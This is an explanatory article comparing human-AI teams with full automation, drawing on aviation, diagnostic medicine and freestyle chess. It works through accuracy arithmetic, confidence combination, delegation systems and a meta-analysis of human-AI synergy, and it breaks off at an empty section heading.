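# Human-AI partnership versus full automation: the evidence from aviation and medicine

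## Human alone, machine alone, and both together

In a human-AI partnership, a person and an automated system work on the same task, and the person keeps some control over the result. Under full automation, the machine decides and acts with no human judgement on the individual case. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation in general as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. Airline pilots have shared their work with such devices for decades, and doctors increasingly consult artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read scans or suggest diagnoses. People in both fields often claim that the human and the machine together do better than either alone. Testing that claim requires measuring the human alone, the machine alone, and both together, but many studies measure only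 two of the three.

### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, distinguishes two ways in which a combination can succeed. If H, M and HM are the scores of the human, the machine and the pair on the same cases, augmentation means that the pair does better than the same human alone (HM > H), and synergy means that it does better than the better of the two alone (HM > max(H, M)). Synergy therefore implies augmentation, but a pair can achieve augmentation without synergy if it does better than the human but no better than the machine.

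Imagine a clinic that screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease:

| Arrangement | Diseased people flagged (of 100) | Healthy people cleared (of 900) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70 | 810 | 880 |
| Machine alone | 90 | 855 | 945 |
| Doctor with machine | 80 | 828 | 908 |

The doctor makes 28 more correct decisions with the machine than without it, which is augmentation. The pair still makes 37 fewer than the machine alone, so there is no synergy. Researchers who recorded only the top and bottom rows would report a success and could not know that the doctor's involvement had reduced the number of correct decisions.

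The table also contains the two standard measures of diagnostic accuracy. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases correctly flagged, is 70% for the doctor, 90% for the machine and 80% for the pair. Specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, is 90%, 95% and 92% respectively. Researchers report the two separately because a single accuracy figure can mislead when disease is rare. Someone who cleared every person in this clinic without looking would make 900 correct decisions, more than the doctor, but would miss every case of the disease. Raising one measure also tends to lower the other, since a reader who flags more readily catches more disease but raises more false alarms. If a pair gains sensitivity and loses specificity, whether it has improved depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

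Outcome feedback means telling the person, after a case, what the correct answer was. Without it, a doctor can't learn which of the machine's suggestions were wrong, and so has little basis for deciding when to overrule it. A radiologist who clears a scan may not learn for years, if ever, that the patient had a tumour.

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation is the useful test where law, ethics or safety prevents full automation. If a doctor must sign every diagnosis, for example, the machine cannot work alone. They add that most people who praise human-AI systems have synergy in mind, since otherwise one would use the better of the two. The difference matters in practice because the average combination in their review did better than the human alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

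### Ways of sharing the work

"Both together" covers several quite different arrangements:

- Advice: the machine recommends and the human makes the final decision, as when a program marks a suspicious region on a scan and a radiologist decides what to do about it.
- Delegation: a rule set beforehand assigns each case or subtask to the human or to the machine. A screening programme might let the machine clear the scans it scores as lowest-risk and send the rest to radiologists.
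- Human monitoring: the machine does the task while the human watches and takes over if something goes wrong. A pilot does this when the autopilot is flying.
- Machine intervention: the human does the task and the machine steps in at a limit, for instance when a pilot's command would stall the aircraft.

Experimenters have studied these arrangements very unevenly. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the human made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the machine in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages therefore describe the results of machine advice and should not be applied to a pilot monitoring an autopilot.

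Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four functions that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each can be automated to a different degree. The scale for decisions and actions has ten levels. At level 1 the human works unaided. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts on its own and keeps the human less and less informed. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

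A system can be highly automated for one function and much less so for another. A program that reads a scan and reports a probable cancer automates much of the analysis but none of the action. An autopilot holding an altitude that the captain chose automates the action but not the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers judge each option first by its effects on the human (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill), and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They put the human first because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Separate measurements of H and M are therefore not enough to work out HM, because a doctor who checks a machine's reading is doing a different job from one who reads the scan unaided.

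### Cockpit automation and diagnostic AI

An autopilot steers an aircraft to hold a heading, altitude or route the crew selected. An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a chosen speed. Flight-envelope protection limits commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range of speed, bank or angle to the oncoming air. Engineers base the rules for all three on the known physics of the aircraft and can test the result against a written specification.

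Developers build current diagnostic AI differently from conventional cockpit automation. They train it on many past cases with known answers, and nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a diseased scan from a healthy one. They estimate its error rate by testing it on further cases, but the estimate may not hold at a hospital with different scanners or patients. Conventional cockpit automation tends to go wrong when a sensor feeds it false data or when the crew misunderstand which mode it is in, and the crew can often see the effect on their instruments within seconds. A diagnostic system's errors are scattered among cases that look ordinary, and the correct answer may become known late or not at all.

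These differences rule out some comparisons. The reliability of autopilots is not evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate enough to work unsupervised. The safety record of airlines does not show that pilots and automation perform better together than either would alone, because airliners fly with both and there is no record of comparable whole flights with only one. It is fairer to compare people in similar roles. A pilot watching a dependable autopilot and a radiologist checking a dependable scan-reading system both have to stay alert for a rare failure, and both may lose practice at the task itself. An AI system that only advises a doctor is more like a cockpit warning, which the crew must interpret and act on, than an autopilot.

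### Friedman's "fundamental theorem"

Medicine has its own well-known argument for partnership. In *A "Fundamental Theorem" of Biomedical Informatics*, Friedman (2009) proposed that a person working with an information resource will be "better" than the same person without it. (Biomedical informatics is the study of how people use information in health care and medical research.) The theorem does not compare this partnership with the resource alone, and many information resources, such as a searchable database of journal articles, could not diagnose anybody.

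*Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics* (Scott, de Keizer and Georgiou, 2019) sets out the three corollaries Friedman attached to his theorem: informatics is more about people than technology; the resource must offer something the person does not already know; and whether the theorem holds depends on an interaction between person and resource whose results nobody can predict. The third corollary is hard to reconcile with the word "theorem". Maojo and Kulikowski objected on that ground in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'* (2013), calling the proposal an intuitive hypothesis that nobody can deduce or demonstrate. Their further claim that it is too generic to falsify seems too strong. Once researchers name a task and a measure, a trial can show that a tool made doctors perform worse, and Maojo and Kulikowski themselves point to badly planned computer systems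 that harmed the work they were meant to help.

Some later writers have turned the theorem into a claim of synergy. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) states it as human and computer combined "will outperform either alone", and presents studies in which AI alone beat doctors who had access to the same AI as evidence against it. These results contradict the synergy version but not Friedman's own claim, because the doctors may still have done better with the AI than they would have without it.

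*Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) restates Friedman correctly, then goes further by proposing that a health system that learns and continuously optimises the collaboration between humans and AI will outperform either alone. The article is a viewpoint and reports no data. Its claim also depends largely on the word "optimises". If a hospital did worse than its AI would have done alone, a defender could answer that the hospital had not yet optimised. For a particular task, the best division of work might also give the human no cases, and the system would then equal the AI rather than outperform it.

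### Chess: a partnership that won for a time

In chess, synergy seems to have occurred and then ended. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, described it in an essay excerpted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). Groups of strong grandmasters entered with several computers each, but the winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once, according to a further excerpt in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat either a strong computer alone or a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

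Eight such tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008, and *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a "centaur" (a human-machine team in which the human makes the final decision) consistently took the top rank. The programs of the time already played better than any human, so the humans were adding something to a stronger partner. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes the human's usual job as deciding which program to follow when several gave conflicting advice, so the human's contribution was often something other than chess judgement.

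Tournament entrants chose their own programs, hardware and methods, so a title shows that one team beat the unaided programs that entered, but not how much a given program gained from human help. The teams' moves were less impressive than their results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan used a later and stronger program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but fell just short of parity with the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors.

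Shoresh and Loewenstein tried to isolate the skill of choosing between partners. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players somewhat below master level, with Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself. Where the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" picked one. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, scoring 1 for a win and half a point for a draw. With partners of similar strength, Maia alone averaged 0.40 per game and Leela 0.35. A manager choosing at random landed between them. A strong chess engine acting as manager raised the team to about 0.50, and a network trained only to learn which partner did better in which positions reached 0.54, although it never saw the moves that the partners proposed. Knowing the partners was worth more than knowing chess. (The strong engine would have scored 0.94 had it played its own moves, so a team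 can show synergy over its members and still be a poor use of its manager.)

They then kept Maia the same and used increasingly strong versions of Leela. Both managers still beat Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but neither did at the two wider gaps. A manager with access to simulations of how each choice would play out improved on Leela at every gap. Maia therefore still had the better move occasionally, but the ordinary managers failed to identify those moves. No people took part in these games, and Maia copies human moves but not a human's sense of when to trust an engine. The simulation therefore offers a plausible mechanism for the decline of centaurs, but it does not show what happened in games with human players.

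Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines, offers some evidence on how much humans add to machines. Edwards, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls winning a 1996 invitational with nine more wins than losses, when engines were too weak to matter. In 2016 the new world champion told an interviewer that no significant result was possible without engines, and 87% of the games in his final had been draws (The Washington Times, 2016). Edwards won the title in the final that ended in 2022, with two wins and fourteen draws. A forum tally, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, lists 119 draws in that final's 136 games, and a single player lost 13 of the other 17. These figures suggest that human guidance had nearly stopped making a difference between engine users, but they cannot show how an engine alone would have fared, because every finalist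 could use one.

Chess engines alone had overtaken the best human-machine teams by 2017, according to a 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, which predicts that autonomous AI will surpass AI-aided doctors in the same way (summarised in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). Kasparov came to a similar view of the wider contest between humans and machines at chess. In passages quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, he describes the period of real competition as a dot on the timeline, now over. Marginal Revolution recounts that for some years the engines were so strong that a human gained nothing by choosing among them. Engines built on quite different principles later made the choice worthwhile again, but a program now makes it.

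## Why a pair can beat its better member

A doctor working with a diagnostic AI has to decide when to follow it. When the doctor and the AI agree, their joint answer is normally the one they both gave, so the pair can do better or worse than its better member only in cases where the two disagree.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows cancer, and a human is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the human is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the AI gets wrong than on others. Both are then right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases, only the AI on 18%, only the human on 8%, and neither on 2%.

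The human and the AI disagree on 26% of cases. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one member of the pair is right in each of these cases. If the pair settles these disagreements correctly with probability *p*, its accuracy is 72 + 26*p* per cent. To beat the AI's 90%, *p* must exceed 18/26, or about 69%.

In practice, the human and the AI tend to make errors on the same cases, since a blurred scan is harder for both. In the right-hand column below, their individual accuracies are unchanged, but they fail together more often.

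| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 76% |
| Only the AI right | 18% | 14% |
| Only the human right | 8% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 6% |
| Accuracy of the pair (%) | 72 + 26*p* | 76 + 18*p* |
| *p* needed to beat the AI | above 69% | above 78% |
| Best possible accuracy | 98% | 94% |

The more the human's and the AI's errors overlap, the lower the pair's highest possible accuracy and the more skill it needs in settling disagreements to beat its better member. The pair must settle a larger share of disagreements correctly than the better member gets right, because it could match that share by always following that member. Settling each disagreement by coin toss gives 85% accuracy in both columns, halfway between the human and the AI.

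The human would improve from 80% to 90% by always following this AI, which is augmentation without any human judgement. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes this point about the many studies in which people did better with an AI that was more accurate than they were.

A human who always keeps their own view settles only 8 of the 26 disagreements correctly, or 31%, and the pair scores 80%, the same as the human alone. How far the pair falls short of its better member depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, again with independent errors, the human would be the better member and the pair would match them. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the pair would score 19 percentage points below the AI alone.

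Most people overrule the AI only sometimes. In the independent case, the AI is wrong and the human right in 8 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right and the human wrong in 18. A human who corrects the AI in half of the 8 must wrongly overrule it in fewer than 4 of the 18 for the pair to beat the AI alone. With the 99% AI, the human is right and the AI wrong in less than one case in 100, and the reverse is true in nearly 20, so the human would have to settle 96% of disagreements correctly just to match the AI's accuracy. This may be part of the reason Vaccaro and colleagues found gains from combination where the human was the better member and losses where the AI was.

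### Combining answers by confidence

One way to settle a disagreement is to ask how sure each side is. The standard method uses log-odds. The odds of a probability *P* are *P*/(1 − *P*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose that the human's evidence and the machine's are conditionally independent, meaning that among patients with the disease (and likewise among those without it) one tells you nothing about the other. Bayes' theorem then gives:

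combined log-odds = human's log-odds + machine's log-odds − log-odds of the base rate

The base rate is how common the disease is among such patients. Both estimates already include it, so the formula subtracts it once. When yes and no are equally common, the last term is zero. With two members, the rule is then to follow the more confident one.

Confidence helps only if it varies from case to case. If the AI reports 90% on every case and the human 80%, the odds in a disagreement are 9 to 4 in the AI's favor, a 69% chance that the AI is right. The rule therefore always follows the AI, and the pair scores 90%. Now suppose that the human is right on 95% of one half of the cases and 65% of the other. The AI is right on 99% and 81% of the two halves of a separate, unrelated split, and both report these figures accurately. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 90%, but following the more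 confident member now gives 93.5%, because the pair follows the human when the human is at 95% and the AI at 81%. The formula's *p* has risen to about 83%.

Independent evidence can help even more when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients have it, and a doctor and a machine each estimate a patient's risk at 20% from independent evidence, the formula gives a combined risk of 86%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which neither the doctor nor the AI alone could be confident enough to start treatment. But if both had based their estimates on the same blood test, the correct estimate would still be 20%, and adding the log-odds would count the test twice.

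People do treat overlapping evidence as separate, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model a doctor who makes this mistake with an AI's recommendation, some of which rests on facts the doctor has already weighed. Seeing the recommendation can make this doctor worse, whereas it could never hurt someone who combined the evidence perfectly, since they could always ignore it. When little of the AI's information duplicates the doctor's, even a weak AI helps. At moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the doctor worse, and only a stronger one produces synergy. At high overlap, the best arrangement switches directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. In all three cases, full automation eventually performs best if the AI keeps improving and the doctor's use of it does not. These results come from a mathematical model and depend on the doctor never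 learning to discount the shared evidence.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for combining human and machine judgments that estimates their overlap rather than assuming there is none. The researchers asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks did the same task separately. In the model, the human and the machine each have an underlying score for every category of each photograph. These scores are higher on average for the correct category, and the two sets may be correlated. The researchers took the machine's scores from its output and inferred the human's from the chosen category and confidence rating. They fitted the model to photographs with known answers and used it to compute the most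 probable category for the rest.

The estimated correlation between human and machine errors was about 0.4, against about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A machine could therefore give a person a better second opinion than another person could, even if the machine was less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a mixed pair beat both two humans and two machines, which is a different test from synergy. The mixed pair did so only within a fairly narrow band where human and machine were about equally accurate. Their calculations suggest that the band would be wider, but still limited, if the errors were uncorrelated.

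Taking confidence into account improved accuracy considerably on the most distorted photographs. Combining the human's and the machine's answers without it gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the human's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the machine's instead raised it to 70.7%. Using both, and correcting for the categories each tended to confuse, raised it to 74.8%.

The participants never saw the machines' answers, and a formula made every final choice. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically, as some have since done with diagnoses from doctors and large language models. It is much less well understood when a person reads the machine's output and then decides.

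Even when a formula combines the answers, following the more confident side is ideal only if both sides are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people and AI systems both often fail this condition. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) show how small the possible gain from pairing can be. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and to people recruited online. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority human answer was right on 49.9%. The humans were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, compared with the roughly 15% expected if their errors were independent.

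Choosing perfectly between the human's and the AI's answers would still have raised accuracy to about 78%. Choosing by confidence raised it to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, even after Xu and colleagues had recalibrated both sides' confidence on separate questions. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a human. The participants were not specialists. Experts might have found more of the AI's mistakes, but it would have been just as hard to send them the right questions.

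### The "no free lunch" theorem

Good calibration does not guarantee success either. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider two or more agents, human or machine, who each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. All of them are calibrated. An agent working alone answers yes when its probability is above one half. A collaboration strategy is a fixed, deterministic rule that takes the agents' probabilities and returns yes or no, and its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. The theorem needs two definitions:

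- A strategy is *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent.
- A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always returns the answer of one particular agent, whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. (If that agent's probability is exactly one half, the strategy must return the same fixed answer every time.)

According to the theorem, "Every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative." This means that any rule that sometimes overrides its favoured agent when no agent is certain will, in some setting, do worse than every agent it combines. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident agent are all such rules.

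The proof works by constructing such settings. Here is a small one on the same pattern, with 100 patients and the rule "follow the more confident":

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Diseased | 78% | 100% | Right |
| 10 | Healthy | 78% | 33% | Wrong |
| 5 | Diseased | 100% | 33% | Right |
| 35 | Diseased | 100% | 78% | Right |
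| 10 | Healthy | 33% | 78% | Wrong |
| 5 | Diseased | 33% | 100% | Right |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 45 patients a 78% chance of having the disease, and 35 of them have it. The doctor and the AI are each right on 85 patients when working alone, but the rule is right on only 80. The 78% figure is accurate across all the patients who receive it, but badly wrong for the 10 on whom the other party disagrees. Settling a disagreement requires knowing how often an agent is right *given the other's answer*, which calibration doesn't measure because it describes each agent separately.

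The theorem does not show that a pair cannot beat its better member. It denies that any such rule is safe in every setting, and several ways around it remain:

- If the agents' evidence is known to be independent, adding log-odds works.
- If one agent is completely certain, and calibrated, following that agent is always safe. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious errors. A confidence of 95% is not enough.
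- If records exist of what both agents said and what turned out to be true, a rule can learn from them. In the table, records would reveal that 78% from one party and 33% from the other always means a healthy patient, and a rule that used this would get all 100 right.

The result also applies only to the number of correct yes-or-no answers. If the aim is instead to give probabilities with a small squared error, averaging the agents' probabilities is never worse than the worst agent. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers. Their strategies use only the probabilities, whereas a radiologist who disagrees with a machine can look at the scan again.

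### Learning which cases to hand over

Such records can guide delegation. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019) describes an early form of delegation, in which an AI diagnosed the X-rays it was confident about, more than half of them, and passed the rest to a group of radiologists. The combination diagnosed pneumonia more accurately than either the AI or the radiologists alone. That rule assumed that the AI should hand over the cases it was less confident about. A learned rule is based on whether clinicians actually did better on those cases.

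*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), a study mostly by researchers at Google and DeepMind, describes a system of this sort called CoDoC. It is added to an existing diagnostic AI and does not use the scans themselves. For each past case it needs only the AI's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's opinion, and the true answer from a biopsy or other test. From these it estimates, at each score, how often the clinician and the AI were right about diseased patients and about healthy ones. An adjustable weight sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. CoDoC refers a new case to the clinician if, under that weighting, the clinician is estimated to do better at that score. Otherwise it uses the AI's answer. In the typical pattern shown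 in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), the AI decides cases with very low or very high scores and the clinician decides those in a middle range.

Diseased cases are scarce in screening data, so the estimates at any single score are unreliable. CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. On one American set of mammograms (breast X-rays) with few cancers, smoothing worked better on new cases than searching for the best cut-off scores.

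The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine each scan and a third opinion may settle a disagreement. All three arrangements have results:

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, handing cases to the two-reader process | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The gain in specificity was statistically significant against both alternatives. The small gain in sensitivity was not the target at this setting. CoDoC also cut the average number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. (Dvijotham and colleagues put the fall in false alarms at 25%, though the specificities in the table imply about a fifth.)

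Dvijotham and colleagues got less favourable results for tuberculosis. They tried CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka. With three of the systems, it did better than both the radiologists and the AI alone, but with the two most accurate it did not. For those two, they then trained a much more flexible rule on the test cases and their answers, and even this produced almost no gain. The radiologists may well have been right on some X-rays that these systems misread, but the systems' scores did not distinguish those X-rays from the rest.

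All of this was simulation on historical data, and Dvijotham and Cemgil state that nobody ran the system in a real clinic. The recorded opinions came from clinicians reading the full range of cases, and a radiologist who received only the ambiguous third might read them more carefully or tire sooner. The learned rule is also specific to one AI, one group of readers and one population, so a hospital that differs in any of these needs to check the rule against its own cases.

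Delegation works best when the two parties are good at different things. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, or advanced scarring of the liver, while a deep learning model was better at recognising early scarring. A rule for dividing the cases reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by between 73.7% and 92.0%, depending on the group of patients.

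### What the machine's inputs leave out

A human and a machine who study the same image can still make different errors, as the photograph experiment showed. Their errors differ more reliably when one has information the other lacks. Amin and colleagues give the example of a doctor who notices during a consultation that the patient looks fatigued, while the AI has only test results and past records. They measure the AI's worth to a doctor by how much it adds to what the doctor already knows. Likewise, a doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it by contributing a relevant fact that it lacks.

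The medical datasets contain gaps of this kind. The five tuberculosis systems received only the X-ray, without the patient's symptoms, history or age. At an American screening centre where Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC, the radiologists could consult tomosynthesis, a form of breast X-ray that shows the tissue in layers. CoDoC raised sensitivity by 6.9 points over the radiologists alone, or specificity by 3.2 points, depending on the setting, and also beat the AI. The additional images may have contributed, but the AI had also become less accurate on this population, which it had not trained on, and the results do not separate the two effects.

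Having information the machine lacks helps only if the human can tell when it should change the answer. A doctor who overrules the machine whenever a patient looks tired will introduce more errors than they correct if most tired patients are well. The advantage can also be temporary, because a clinic can start recording the missing information and supply it to the machine, even though a better algorithm alone could not recover it.

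## What the pooled experiments show

Most of the methods in the previous section settled disagreements by formula. Researchers need experiments to find out how well people settle them after seeing the machine's answer. One experiment covers only a few tasks and one group of participants, so researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

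### Hedges' *g*

Experiments score performance in different units, such as the percentage of correct answers, the size of the error in an estimate, or the minutes a task took. Averaging them requires a common scale, and Hedges' *g* is a standard choice:

*g* = correction × (pair's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The correction is a number slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples, which would otherwise exaggerate the difference. When a lower score is better, as with time or errors, researchers reverse the sign, so a positive *g* always means the pair beat the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

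Converting a pooled *g* into a number of extra correct diagnoses requires knowing how much participants' accuracy varies. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.64 corresponds to a gain of 6.4 points, and a *g* of −0.23 to a loss of 2.3 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the gain and loss would be half as large.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the journal version of the review introduced earlier, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the pair. Of the 5,126 papers the search found, 74 met the criteria. These contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effects because many tested several conditions or used several measures. Effects from the same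 experiment tend to be similar, so the statistical model grouped them by experiment instead of treating all 370 as independent.

The results depend on the baseline:

| Pair compared with | Pooled *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

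A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true averages that fit the data. On average, human-AI pairs performed much better than their weaker member and slightly worse than their stronger one.

The results behind these averages vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in synergy is not due to sampling error. Of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning the pair scored higher than both the human alone and the AI alone. Some of those gains were probably too small to distinguish from chance.

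The best predictor of synergy was which member was better alone. On average, the pair beat both members when the human was better (*g* = 0.46) but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54), although in the latter case it improved on the human by more than usual (*g* = 0.74). The AI was better in 249 of the 370 effects, so the overall loss partly reflects which experiments researchers had chosen to run. A rough calculation from the averages of 0.46 and −0.54 suggests that the overall figure would have been about zero if the human had been better in slightly more than half of the effects instead of a third.

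Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which adding a person to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Nobody could therefore have predicted from the AI's accuracy alone whether adding a person would help.

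Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they formed the hypothesis after seeing the results. The human and the AI were also closer in accuracy on the bird task (8 points apart, against 18 on the review task), and by the arithmetic of the previous section, a smaller gap makes it easier for the pair to beat its better member.

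### Decisions, creation and planned delegation

Vaccaro and colleagues separated decision tasks, in which participants chose among set options or gave a number, from creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. Decision tasks showed a loss (*g* = −0.27), while creation tasks showed a gain (*g* = 0.19). The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain for creation, based on only 34 effects, was not (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). The proposed explanation is that creation tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts, such as standard wording, that the AI can fill in.

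Diagnosis is mostly a decision task, and the effect varies more by type of decision than the pooled −0.27 suggests. Yes-or-no questions showed a clear loss (−0.53), and numerical estimates a larger one (−0.81). Choosing among several categories showed no clear effect (0.11, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.39). Tasks based on images showed an effect near zero (0.07), while those based on tables of numbers showed a large loss (−1.08). The image result may offer radiologists only limited reassurance, because the pairs in those experiments also did much better than the AI alone, which suggests that many of the AI systems were weak. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so they cannot say how much of the difference comes from the type of data and how much from whether the human or the AI was better at the task.

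Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. But Berger and colleagues later reanalysed the same 74 papers and found signs that the effect depends on whether participants also received outcome feedback.

The three experiments with a planned division of labour supplied only four effects, with an average *g* of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether delegation helps. Individually, they went as follows:

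- Physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and gave it feedback on particular features, and the AI then produced the assessment. This arrangement was 93% accurate, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
- An AI learned both to classify images and to predict how well a human would classify them, then kept the images on which it expected to do better. The combination was 84% accurate, against 67% for the human and 75% for the AI.
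- An AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own, but above the AI's 4.7.

In the first two, people and the AI each did what they were better at. In the third, the AI wrote the first draft, even though people wrote better summaries without an AI draft.

### Age, exclusions and rare errors

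The search ended in mid-2023, and most of the experiments tested systems older than that. For 65 of the 370 effects, the researchers wrote the "AI" output themselves instead of using a working system, a common way of controlling how often the output is wrong. The average for synergy rose from −0.56 among papers published in 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a potential sign of progress, possibly because researchers had begun designing for synergy, but add that any progress was slow compared with that of AI itself. The intervals for the last two years include zero, so the trend does not establish that recent human-AI pairs outperform the better of the two working alone.

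It is hard to guess what the same analysis would find with current systems. Better AI would outperform humans on more tasks, and on such tasks the pairs did worse than the AI alone. But large language models have also made open-ended work much more common, and the pairs' early results on that kind of work were more encouraging.

The entry rules excluded some relevant evidence. Requiring all three scores ruled out the many studies that compared a pair only with unaided people, as well as tasks that neither a human nor an AI can do alone, on which a partnership would have the most to offer. The rules also excluded simulations, including delegation systems tested only on past records. Tests for publication bias (journals' tendency to publish positive results) found it in the augmentation figures but found no sign of it in the synergy figures. The augmentation figure of 0.64 is therefore probably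 too high, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not try to correct it.

A referee raised a more basic objection, which appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved more to catch rare, disastrous errors than to raise average accuracy, and that comparing averages does not measure how well people catch such errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the final paper that this may be a reason to include a person even where the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, and they recommend scoring errors by how serious their consequences are. Their meta-analysis therefore cannot rule out such a benefit, but separate evidence is needed to show that people do catch these errors.

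### What the participants knew

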